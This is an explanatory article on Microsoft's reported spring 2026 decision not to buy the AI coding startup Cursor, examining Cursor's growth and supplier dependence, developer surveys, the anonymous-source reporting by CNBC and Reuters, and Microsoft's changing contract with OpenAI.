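# Microsoft's decision not to buy Cursor in 2026

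## What was Cursor, and how did it compare with GitHub Copilot?

In spring 2026 Microsoft considered buying Cursor, a fast-growing maker of AI coding tools, but decided against it. Reuters' *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* (2026) reports that people inside Microsoft doubted regulators would approve the deal because the company already owned GitHub Copilot. Shortly afterwards Cursor made a deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought it that August for $60 billion in stock.

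The outcome of a merger review would have depended largely on what Cursor and GitHub Copilot did and how closely they competed. In such a review, a competition authority clears a deal, clears it with conditions, or tries to stop it. Both products are AI coding assistants, programs that work inside the editor where a developer writes software. They propose the next few lines, explain existing code and rewrite passages on request. Both can also act as coding agents, AI systems that search, edit and run code over many steps from a plain-language instruction. If a developer types that customers should be able to log in with a phone number, the agent looks for the files that deal with logins, changes them, runs the project's tests, reads any errors and tries again.

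The assistant runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and used to build many kinds of products. The company that sells the assistant can rent a model instead of owning one, and it then usually pays by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Agents use many tokens because they read whole files and make repeated attempts, and this became important to Cursor's finances.

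### Cursor's origins and product

Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in 2022. The company does business under the name of its product, Cursor. (SpaceX renamed the app Grok Build on 30 November 2026.) In October 2023 the founders announced an $8 million seed round, a startup's first sizeable outside investment, led by the OpenAI Startup Fund. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, also invested, so from the beginning Cursor had backers with close ties to companies it would later compete with.

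The founders built Cursor as a fork, or modified copy, of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used open-source editor, which was quicker than writing an editor from scratch. Developers who knew VS Code found much the same windows and menus in Cursor. The founders could also change any part of the program to suit the AI, whereas the maker of an add-on has to work within what the editor allows. Cursor was therefore built on Microsoft's software while competing with Microsoft's assistant.

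Early versions of Cursor completed code, answered questions about a whole project and changed several lines at once. Agents later became a larger part of the product. Version 2.0, released in October 2025, let a developer run several agents in parallel, each on its own copy of the project. The company also released agents for the web, mobile phones and the command line. In July 2025 it added Bugbot, which reviews proposed code changes on GitHub. Cursor also bought Supermaven, a code-completion startup, in November 2024, and Koala in July 2025, mainly for engineers who could make the product suitable for large corporate buyers. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Graphite, a code-review startup.

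The push toward large buyers seems to have worked. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, attributes about 60 percent of Cursor's revenue to large corporate customers, whereas the company had earlier relied on individual developers. Sacra also reports that more than 50,000 engineering teams use Cursor and that nearly 70 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, are customers. A corporation may count as a customer when a single team has subscriptions, so the Fortune 1000 figure may overstate how widely those companies use Cursor. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analyst note on the purchase, reports more than one million daily users.

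### Revenue and valuation

Nearly every published figure for Cursor's sales is annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing this quickly, that figure differs greatly from actual sales over a year. Cursor's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million at the start of 2025 to about $1.2 billion at the end. Assuming straight-line growth between the reported figures suggests that its actual revenue for the year was roughly $600 million.

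Cursor was a private company and published no regular accounts, so the figures come from several sources. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, traces the earlier figures to an analyst's estimate, press reports and one statement by Cursor. The main source for early 2026 is Bloomberg, whose number TechCrunch's *Sources* (2026) repeats in a report on Cursor's fundraising talks. Quartz describes the same talks and gives the valuations at the start and end of 2025.

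| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $100 million | $2.5 billion | Analyst's estimate in Silicon Canals; Quartz |
| June 2025 | $500 million | $9.9 billion | Press reports in Silicon Canals; Cursor's confirmation of its funding round |
| November 2025 | Over $1 billion | $29.3 billion | Cursor's statement in Silicon Canals; Quartz |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | | Estimate by Sacra |
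| February 2026 | $2 billion | | Bloomberg, in TechCrunch |
| April 2026 | | About $50 billion, in talks | TechCrunch; Quartz |
| May 2026 | $3 billion | | Bloomberg, 21 May |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | | Estimate by Sacra |

The two figures for May 2026 may differ mostly because they cover different dates. Cursor's annualised revenue grew twentyfold from January 2025 to February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that pace, it would have risen from $2 billion in February to a little over $3 billion in April and $4 billion in May, so both figures could be right if Bloomberg's is based on April's sales and Sacra's on May's. Still, Sacra's is an outside estimate, and Bloomberg's is safer to use as the upper end for the period when Microsoft was deciding. The latest public figure when SpaceX announced its option on 21 April was $2 billion.

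Cursor's revenue doubled roughly every two months in the first half of 2025, going from $100 million to $500 million in five months. Quartz wrote in April 2026 that revenue was reportedly doubling at that rate, but Sacra makes the claim only for the climb to $500 million. The next doubling, to $1 billion, took about five months, and the one after it, to $2 billion, took about three. Two people told TechCrunch that Cursor was forecasting more than $6 billion by the end of 2026. That would have meant tripling in ten months, which is slower than before but still extraordinary for a company of that size.

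Cursor's valuation rose twentyfold between January 2025 and April 2026 because its sales did. Investors valued it at a similar multiple of annualised revenue throughout: about 25 in January 2025, 20 in June, 29 in November and 25 in the talks of April 2026 (using February's revenue). The valuation would therefore hold only as long as the growth did, and the company had a problem sustaining that growth.

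### Dependence on rival suppliers

Cursor bought its most important input, AI models, from companies that later became its competitors. Sacra's *Cursor at $65M ARR*, a profile based on figures for November 2024, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the core reasoning and wrote the code. Cursor trained its own smaller models for tasks that had to be fast, such as predicting the next edit or applying a change to a file. At that point the suppliers mostly sold models and Cursor sold an editor, so their interests were largely compatible.

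Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May. Codex answers questions about a project's code, fixes bugs and submits proposed changes for review, according to IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now*. Cursor also charged customers for these features. According to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis for Sacra, Claude Code had passed Cursor in annualised revenue by late 2025, and by February 2026 it was at $2.5 billion compared with Cursor's $2 billion.

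Anthropic has a price advantage over Cursor because it is both a supplier and a competitor. When a developer uses Claude Code, Anthropic bears only the cost of running its model, whereas Cursor pays that cost plus whatever margin Anthropic charges. This hurt Cursor's finances. TechCrunch's sources said that the company had negative gross margins until shortly before April 2026, meaning that the product cost more to run than customers paid for it. The same cost pressure affected customers in July 2025, after Cursor replaced the 500 requests in its $20 monthly plan with a cap based on how much computing each request used. Some subscribers faced unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and gave refunds.

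The supply could also stop, as it later did when OpenAI ended its contract with Cursor after the sale to SpaceX. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, adds that Cursor was among OpenAI's five biggest customers at the start of 2026 and that OpenAI put the partnership at over $1 billion in annualised revenue by that spring. If that is what Cursor was paying, a third of the $3 billion that Bloomberg reported was going to one supplier, before any payment to Anthropic. Truell answered that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, replied that token volume is no guide to revenue. Both claims could be true, because an expensive model can account for a large share of the bill with a small share of the traffic, and Cursor may have moved much of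 its work elsewhere by September, when Truell was speaking. But OpenAI had a reason to make the loss it took for its principles look large, Truell had a reason to make it look small, and neither published the figures.

Asplund also describes a problem with Cursor's product, in addition to its costs. Claude Code ran in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, released in November 2025, it could complete a task from start to finish. The quality of the editor mattered less as agents did more of the work alone, and the editor was the part Cursor had made itself. According to Asplund, the company declared a state of emergency and prioritized training its own model.

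### Composer and Kimi

Cursor already had its own coding model to build on. It introduced Composer with Cursor 2.0 at the end of October 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's announcement didn't mention that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, but users on X worked this out within a week of the release. Kimi 2.5 is an open-weight model, which means Moonshot publishes the trained parameters so that others can download the model, run it and train it further.

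Cursor did not dispute this. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone into the base, and that the rest was Cursor's own training. Sanger, the co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others.

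Robinson's fraction measures computing, not how much of the model's ability came from the base or from the later training. Without the base's general command of language and code, the later training would have had nothing to work on. It seems fair to say that by March 2026 Cursor could turn a good general model into a competitive coding model, but had not yet shown that it could make a foundation model from scratch.

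Even so, Composer made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI. Those companies can stop serving a customer, but Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi that Cursor has already downloaded and retrained. Composer was also cheaper. TechCrunch's sources credited Composer and inexpensive models such as Kimi with bringing the company to a slight gross profit by April 2026. Sacra's company profile also reports a slight gross profit, but Asplund, writing for Sacra after SpaceX had agreed to the purchase in June, puts the gross margin at about minus 20 percent. The two estimates may include different costs. Either way, Cursor made little or nothing on each sale before paying for staff, research or marketing, and it needed a great deal of computing power to train larger models.

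### Copilot's early lead

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where a large part of the world's developers store and share code, launched Copilot in 2021, a year before Cursor's founders set up their company. Asplund credits GitHub with pioneering AI autocomplete inside the editor. Copilot had little competition for some time. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, recalls in *Deepdive* (2026) that a technology company choosing tools in mid-2024 could simply buy a Copilot licence and open ChatGPT. In the newsletter's survey that year, those two tools drew more mentions than all the others combined. Copilot's annualised revenue in November 2024 was $400 million, according to Asplund, about six times Sacra's estimate for Cursor in the same month.

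The two products grew more alike over time. IT Brew quotes a developer who likes Copilot because it lets him choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Cursor's users could too. Both companies sold to individuals and large firms. The main difference was that Copilot worked inside many editors, including those of other companies, while Cursor's users had to adopt its own editor or one of its separate agents.

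Early in 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers, 75 percent more than a year before. Quartz reported that figure but also cited CNBC's judgement that Cursor had become the dominant force in the market and that Anthropic and OpenAI were also ahead of Microsoft. The Information wrote more cautiously in May 2026 that Copilot "may have lost much of its early lead" to rivals such as Anthropic and Cursor.

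Copilot could add two million subscribers in a year and still lose its lead because companies often buy subscriptions in bulk, and a developer who has one may use it little or prefer another tool. Subscriber numbers are also a poor guide to relative revenue when a rival's customers pay by usage. Nadella gave Copilot's subscriber numbers but not its revenue, so there is no later Copilot revenue figure to compare with Cursor's $2 billion or $3 billion.

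### What the surveys count

Surveys of developers come closer to measuring actual use, although they disagree widely. JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, ran two of the largest. It surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers worldwide in January 2026 for *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), and more than 15,000 between May and July for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports a shorter poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April.

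| Survey | What the percentage counts | Copilot | Cursor | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, January 2026 | Developers who use the tool at work | 29% | 18% | 18% | 3% |
| Stack Overflow, late April 2026 | Respondents who used it in the last six months | 61% | 20% | 51% | 20% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Developers who use the tool at work | 21% | 12% | 39% | 16% |

These percentages are not market shares, because many developers use more than one tool. Stack Overflow's four figures add up to about 150 percent for this reason, and adding Copilot's users to Cursor's would not show how large a merged company would have been. Stack Overflow also counted anyone who had tried a tool in the previous six months, which helps explain why its numbers are so much higher.

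JetBrains' figures deserve more weight, in my judgement of the methods a reader can inspect, 

since the company set quotas by region, weighted the answers to match the developer population and kept any mention of AI out of its advertisements for the January survey. It has its own interest in the matter, because it sells coding assistants too, but nothing in the ranking flatters them: about 9 percent of developers used its AI tools in the summer survey.

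Microsoft made its decision between the two JetBrains surveys. In January, Copilot had the most users, and Cursor and Claude Code were tied for second. By the summer, Claude Code had about twice as many users as Copilot and three times as many as Cursor, and Codex had also overtaken Cursor. Cursor's steepest fall was in China, from 28 to 16 percent. The surveys don't support CNBC's description of Cursor as dominant. Cursor was large and growing quickly, but Claude Code was growing faster and had more revenue by February.

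Readers of The Pragmatic Engineer had moved earlier. In its 2025 survey, mentions of Copilot were already falling and those of competitors were rising, though The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) warned that early adopters often take up tools that never reach the mainstream. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2026), based on answers from more than 900 subscribers, showed that Claude Code was the dominant tool by March. These subscribers follow new software and don't represent developers in general, but JetBrains' worldwide sample showed the same ranking a few months later.

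Usage varied with company size. At small startups, 75 percent of the newsletter's respondents used Claude Code and 42 percent used Cursor, according to a summary by COR Summit, while at companies with more than 10,000 employees, 56 percent used Copilot. COR Summit attributes this to slow purchasing, existing contracts with GitHub and IT departments' preference for Microsoft products. JetBrains found a similar pattern in January, with 40 percent of developers at companies of more than 5,000 people using Copilot. Copilot therefore remained strongest among the large corporate buyers that, by Sacra's estimate, provided most of Cursor's revenue.

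Codex's user numbers are harder to estimate. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* reports that Codex had 5 percent as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40 percent as many in January 2026. JetBrains' percentages for January imply about 17 percent. Some difference is expected, because JetBrains asked only about professional use at work and collected its answers before OpenAI released the Codex desktop app, but a gap this wide is a reason not to rely on any single count.

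Other measures rank the tools differently. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts code changes on public GitHub pages that carry the mark of a particular agent. As of 1 December 2026, Claude Code accounted for 83 percent of them, and Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent together for 94 percent, which leaves Copilot outside the top three. But the count excludes private company code and lines that developers accept from autocomplete, which carry no such mark, and it uses different units for different agents. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies took 70 percent of what businesses spent on AI coding in 2026. Both figures date from well after Microsoft's decision, and an authority reviewing the deal in the spring would have seen a less settled market.

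### OpenAI's earlier approaches

OpenAI considered buying Cursor before Microsoft did. It had backed the startup through its fund in 2023, and it explored a purchase in 2024 and again in early 2025, according to Sacra's *Cursor Declines OpenAI Acquisition Offers*. Quartz also mentions two approaches and says Cursor turned both down because its leaders wanted to stay independent. It is unclear how far either approach went. *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) says only that OpenAI "reportedly looked into" an acquisition in early 2025, which could mean anything from an internal discussion to a priced offer.

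Despite the refusals, OpenAI took part in Cursor's November 2025 funding round. By then it was Cursor's investor, supplier and competitor. Refusing also looked worthwhile on paper, since Cursor's valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $29.3 billion in the year of the second approach. By March 2026, investors disagreed about how long Cursor could stay independent. Nusca quotes a Fortune colleague, Allie Garfinkle, who found some investors convinced that a stock-market listing was the only natural outcome, though Cursor would first have to make its sales profitable. Garfinkle found that others expected a very large acquisition, with OpenAI as the likely buyer.

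## What was reported about Microsoft's interest in Cursor?

Microsoft's interest became public only after SpaceX had secured an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX announced on X on 21 April 2026 that it could buy the company for $60 billion later in the year. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*, the post pre-empted a New York Times story that presented the purchase as complete. Anysphere, Cursor's developer, had granted the exclusive option on 19 April. That date comes from Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, which draws on the merger agreement the two companies later signed.

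### CNBC's report

On Wednesday 22 April, CNBC reported that Microsoft had looked at buying Cursor before SpaceX's announcement and had chosen not to make a formal bid. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explored buying Cursor before SpaceX lined up a $60 billion deal* (2026), CNBC relied on two people, who stayed anonymous because the discussions were private. Neowin's *Microsoft almost fought SpaceX for Cursor* attributes the claim that Microsoft decided not to go ahead to only one of them. If Neowin read CNBC correctly, then for three weeks the public evidence that Microsoft had dropped the idea came from one person.

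The outlets that relayed CNBC's story did not pass on a reason for the decision, but some suggested their own. Sean Endicott, writing in Windows Central, thought Cursor was "more of a curiosity than a necessity" for a company that already had Copilot. Neowin suggested that Microsoft might have expected criticism from regulators, or that SpaceX might have made Cursor a better offer. Neowin's guess about regulators matched what Reuters reported in May. Anyone who knew that Microsoft owned Copilot could see the regulatory problem, so Microsoft's staff very probably saw it too. But for the same reason, someone with only partial knowledge could have offered it afterwards as the explanation.

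According to Quartz, CNBC also reported that the SpaceX arrangement surprised prospective investors because it emerged only at the end of Cursor's fundraising. It also surprised many of Cursor's employees, according to Goel and Rollet's Business Insider profile, *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026). Cursor evidently kept a $60 billion negotiation from people who were about to invest in it, so the lack of any earlier leak about Microsoft is poor evidence that the two companies never talked.

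### Reuters' account

On 13 May, Reuters reporters Deepa Seetharaman and Milana Vinn linked Microsoft's search for AI startups to the company's preparations for a future without OpenAI. They cited five people familiar with the search, but fewer than five supported the claims about Cursor.

| Claim | Reported by | People cited |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft looked at buying Cursor | CNBC, 22 April | Two |
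| Microsoft decided against a formal bid | CNBC, 22 April | Two according to Windows Central, one according to Neowin |
| Microsoft is looking for AI startups to buy | Reuters, 13 May | Five |
| Microsoft weighed buying Cursor in the spring | Reuters, 13 May | Four |
| Microsoft backed away because of internal concerns that the deal would fail regulatory scrutiny, given its ownership of GitHub Copilot | Reuters, 13 May | Three |

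The three people who gave the regulatory reason were presumably among the four who knew Microsoft had considered buying Cursor, though Reuters doesn't say so. If so, the fourth person didn't give this reason for dropping the deal. That person may not have known the reason or may not have wanted to discuss it, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed.

Between four and six people told CNBC and Reuters that Microsoft had considered buying Cursor. The exact number is unclear because some of them may have spoken to both. Of the two, only CNBC reported that Microsoft never made a formal offer. Reuters wrote only that Microsoft "backed away".

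Reuters attributes the decision to a belief inside Microsoft about what regulators would do. The article mentions no contact with regulators or warning from them. It dates the episode only to "this spring" and places SpaceX's announcement "shortly after Microsoft walked away". Counting spring from 1 March, Microsoft had about seven weeks at most to consider the purchase and drop it.

Knowing exactly when Microsoft gave up would help test whether regulatory concerns explain its decision. From 19 April, SpaceX's exclusive option stood in the way of any other buyer. Regulatory concerns could have been decisive if Microsoft gave up before then, but if it gave up on 19 or 20 April, Cursor's commitment to SpaceX would have been enough to end its interest. Reuters' wording is consistent with either, though concerns about merger review would more naturally have come up early.

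Neither company confirmed or denied the story. Microsoft declined to comment to CNBC and a Cursor spokesperson did not respond, according to BOL News. Neither company immediately replied to Benzinga, according to *Microsoft Reportedly Eyed Cursor Before SpaceX's $60 Billion Deal*. Cursor declined to comment to Reuters, whose article includes no response from Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft declined to comment on Reuters' report, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Explores AI Startup Deals as It Broadens Strategy Beyond OpenAI* (2026). Large companies routinely refuse to discuss possible acquisitions, whether or not the rumours are true, so these refusals reveal little.

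### What the anonymous sources can support

Reuters attributes its account of Microsoft's internal concerns to people familiar with the matter. They could be Microsoft employees, but they could also be bankers, lawyers, investors or people at other companies.

Several people gave two news organisations compatible accounts, which is good evidence that Microsoft considered buying Cursor. The accounts are weaker evidence of why Microsoft stopped, because people often learn the reasons for a corporate decision second-hand. If the three sources all heard the explanation from one executive, or in one meeting, they count as a single source for it. Reuters does not say how each of them knew.

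The sources' motives are also unknown, but several parties could have benefited from the reports. For someone at Microsoft, fear of regulators is a more comfortable explanation than a refusal by Cursor, a price that was too high or hesitation while SpaceX acted. It also suits a company that would like looser merger control. For Cursor's shareholders, interest from Microsoft made SpaceX's $60 billion price look less unusual, and SpaceX, which was preparing to list on the stock market, had the same reason to want that interest known. People close to Inception, a small startup that was also discussing a deal with Microsoft, could benefit if Microsoft looked like an eager buyer that had just missed its target. MT Newswires ran its item under the label "Market Chatter", with a standard warning that such news "may include rumor and speculation".

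The regulatory explanation is convenient for Microsoft, but it could also hurt the company. It implies that people at Microsoft thought Copilot and Cursor competed closely enough for an authority to stop the merger, and officials could use that against Microsoft the next time it tried to buy a coding tool. Someone inventing an excuse could have chosen a safer one, such as the price. This makes it more likely that the worry about regulators was real, though it doesn't show that it was the reason Microsoft decided not to buy Cursor.

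### How retellings changed the story

Other outlets repeated the story in more definite terms. The Next Web's *Microsoft is quietly shopping for an OpenAI replacement* called Microsoft the "losing bidder", although CNBC had reported that there was no bid and Reuters hadn't reported one. It also changed Reuters' "shortly after" to "days later".

The Next Web also changed the reason for the decision. It wrote that Microsoft did not want to pick a regulatory fight, whereas Reuters had reported concerns that the deal would not pass. The two explanations imply different views of the legal risk, because a company may avoid even a fight it expects to win if a long review would be expensive and leave the target's staff and customers uncertain.

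The same article credits the wider acquisition strategy to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who leads an AI group at Microsoft. Reuters had written only that any deals would add to work already under way, including by teams he leads. The Next Web also called the $10 billion that SpaceX would pay if it did not buy Cursor a "breakup fee", which was partly right. SpaceX had presented the money as payment for joint work, but its filing for the stock-market listing split it into a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion of computing power, according to Goel and Rollet.

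Oninvest attributed the regulatory worry to lawyers. That is plausible, since lawyers would normally assess such a risk, but Reuters had not said who was worried. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) exploring AI startup deals to prepare for life after OpenAI* replaced "regulatory scrutiny" with "antitrust concerns". This smaller change is probably correct, because Microsoft's ownership of a competing product, Copilot, is a matter for competition law and would have had little to do with other kinds of review, such as those for national security.

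*Microsoft Pursues Cursor and Inception Deals After $100B OpenAI Spend* is more misleading. It says Microsoft "paused", which implies that the company could resume when it liked, but SpaceX already held its exclusive option by then. Its headline also mentions a British investigation of Microsoft, which could lead readers to assume that the regulators Microsoft feared were British. That investigation concerned business software, and Reuters did not connect it with Cursor.

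Neowin was already exaggerating the story in April, before Reuters' report. It wrote that Microsoft had nearly fought SpaceX in a "$60 billion AI showdown" and called the people CNBC cited "internal sources". CNBC described them only as having knowledge of the matter, and gave no evidence that Microsoft considered matching SpaceX's price or knew what it was. All these articles derive from CNBC or Reuters, so they add no new sources.

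### Later accounts

Michael Wetter, who runs corporate development at Microsoft, the department that handles acquisitions, testified in court on the day Reuters published its story. Reuters quotes Wetter putting the cost of the partnership with OpenAI at more than $100 billion, including infrastructure and hosting. The story attributes nothing to Wetter about Cursor, and the testimony it reports does not indicate whether Microsoft wanted the startup.

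Goel and Rollet's June profile of Truell doesn't mention Microsoft's interest, and Cursor declined to comment for it. But it offers some evidence on whether Truell would have sold to Microsoft at all, a question that CNBC and Reuters left open. A former employee recalled Truell dismissing talk of an acquisition with the words "It's a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making". Ali Partovi, an early investor who had no inside knowledge of the SpaceX deal, said Truell was among the founders most inclined to hold out. Cursor had also refused OpenAI. Truell did agree to SpaceX's terms in April, but SpaceX was offering the computing power that Cursor needed to train its models. The profile doesn't indicate whether an offer from Microsoft would have tempted him in the same way.

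Nadella discussed Cursor in November 2026, in an interview with Orosz on The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast. Orosz asked how Microsoft could have had no immediate answer to Claude Code when it had both Copilot and VS Code. According to *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026), Nadella replied that Cursor had built a strong agent mode and that Microsoft had matched it. He said Anthropic's model, which moved coding from the editor to the command line, had caught Microsoft off guard.

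If Nadella already thought this in the spring, Microsoft may have wanted Cursor less than the regulatory story implies, since it would have been buying a product it believed it had matched. But he was speaking in November, when SpaceX already owned Cursor and he had good reason to play down the loss. His remarks about the coding tools do not mention a purchase, so they neither confirm nor contradict Reuters's report.

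The documents from the SpaceX deal have so far provided mainly dates and fees. When a listed company agrees to be bought, the documents it sends its shareholders usually describe approaches from other potential buyers, often under labels such as "Party A". Cursor was private and did not have to publish such a history. A full account may therefore depend on someone involved choosing to give one, or on a court ordering the release of internal documents.

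### What is still unknown

No report gives a price that Microsoft discussed. In April, investors were preparing to value Cursor at about $50 billion, so a serious offer would presumably have had to at least match that. SpaceX's $60 billion figure doesn't show what Microsoft was willing to pay.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft ever spoke to Cursor about a purchase. "Looked at" and "weighed" could describe a few weeks of negotiation or an internal memo that Cursor never heard about. In the same article, Reuters reported that Microsoft was "in discussions" with Inception, which suggests that either there were no talks with Cursor or the reporters could not confirm them.

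No outlet named the person who made the decision. A purchase this large would have needed the agreement of Nadella and Microsoft's board, but the idea could have been dropped well before it reached them. If so, "Microsoft backed away" may describe the judgement of a small group of deal-makers and lawyers.

Reuters' sources did not specify which authority worried Microsoft. The FTC or the Department of Justice could have challenged the deal in the United States, and the European Commission or Britain's CMA might have reviewed it too. The legal theory is also uncertain. The reference to Copilot suggests concern that Microsoft and Cursor sold competing products (a horizontal overlap). But Microsoft also owned VS Code and GitHub, and an authority could have objected to how Microsoft might use either.

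## Why would Microsoft want to buy Cursor?

Reuters' sources explained why Microsoft was looking for AI startups, but not why it considered Cursor in particular. The company wanted to be independent of OpenAI, and three people told Reuters that acquisitions could also bring in AI staff and help it build a leading model by 2027. These reasons probably applied to Cursor too, since Reuters describes the Cursor episode as part of the same search. Microsoft may also have wanted to win back developers who preferred Cursor to Copilot. This is more speculative because, although its executives were worried about losing those developers, no source gives that as a reason for buying Cursor.

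### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The deal gave Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's technology and gave OpenAI a guaranteed supply of computing power. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and invested another $10 billion in 2023.

Nadella had doubts about this arrangement before ChatGPT was released. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its first personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew it.) GeekWire reports that Elon Musk's lawyer produced the email when Nadella testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". It could not afford to build separate supercomputers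 for OpenAI and itself, so its own AI teams were short of computing power.

The contract also limited what those teams could do. Two people told Reuters that it barred Microsoft from building a foundation model that could compete with OpenAI's. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes a cap on the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model and a ban on research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still-theoretical AI that could do complex tasks better than people. The ban was to last until 2030, according to Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*, which draws on an interview in Business Insider. Microsoft could still develop smaller language models and image and voice systems, as Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes, but not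 a full replacement for OpenAI's models.

The two companies rewrote these terms twice in six months. The table is based mainly on the summaries Microsoft published on the days of the announcements (Microsoft, 2025; Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | Before 28 October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Forbidden | Allowed, alone or with partners | Allowed |
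| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI; lasts through 2032 | Non-exclusive; lasts through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI could sell developers access to its models | Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same share, until experts verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |

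The October amendment made a purchase like Cursor more useful because it let Microsoft pursue AGI with third parties. Microsoft could now buy a startup that trained models and have its staff work on the largest ones. A size limit remained only for AGI models that used OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft said that limit was well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The April amendment came too late to have prompted Microsoft's interest. The Next Web calls it "the trigger for all of this", but Microsoft had already given up on Cursor when SpaceX announced its option on 21 April, six days before the amendment. Microsoft may have known during the talks that it would lose its exclusivity and looked at Cursor with that in mind, though no source reports this. Between the two amendments, Microsoft and OpenAI maintained publicly that little had changed. They said in a joint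 statement that Azure would host calls to OpenAI's models even when they came from a collaboration with Amazon.

Microsoft also kept its access to the models when it lost exclusivity. Amazon and others could now sell them too, and in return Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft cost Microsoft more. The Information calculated that OpenAI's original promise of 20 percent of its revenue could have come to $135 billion through 2030, and that the new terms would save OpenAI $97 billion, which fits the $38 billion cap that GeekWire cites. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models was secure for six years, so in spring 2026 it wanted independence to prepare for the period after 2032 and to avoid depending on a company that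 was increasingly a competitor.

By then, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to its securities filing of 29 April. Michael Wetter said in court that Microsoft's spending on the partnership, including infrastructure and hosting, totalled more than $100 billion through the end of June 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026). If both figures are right, more than $88 billion went on infrastructure and hosting.

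That money has brought Microsoft returns. OpenAI pays to use Azure, and in October it promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent was then worth about $135 billion. The Information also reported that Microsoft had earned more than $30 billion in revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending. But Wetter testified that many of the costs came before any revenue, so Microsoft had built data centres expecting one startup to fill them. That gives Microsoft good reason to want other sources of AI models, whether or not the partnership has been profitable.

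### Suleyman's team and the 2027 target

Nine days after the October amendment, Mustafa Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. Its chief scientist was Karén Simonyan, who had come to Microsoft with Suleyman in 2024, and the team included researchers hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working toward "self-sufficiency" for about a year and would need several more years to get fully onto that path.

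On 17 March 2026 Nadella moved responsibility for the consumer Copilot assistant away from Suleyman so that he could concentrate on models. In their messages to staff, published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Suleyman promised world-class models "over the next 5 years", and both men wanted the models to make Microsoft's AI products cheaper to run. Suleyman set a closer target in an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), published on 2 April, where he said the aim was to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027. The Next Web attributes that target to Suleyman's memo, but neither message mentions 2027. Microsoft was therefore under a deadline it had publicly set itself in the weeks when it was probably considering Cursor.

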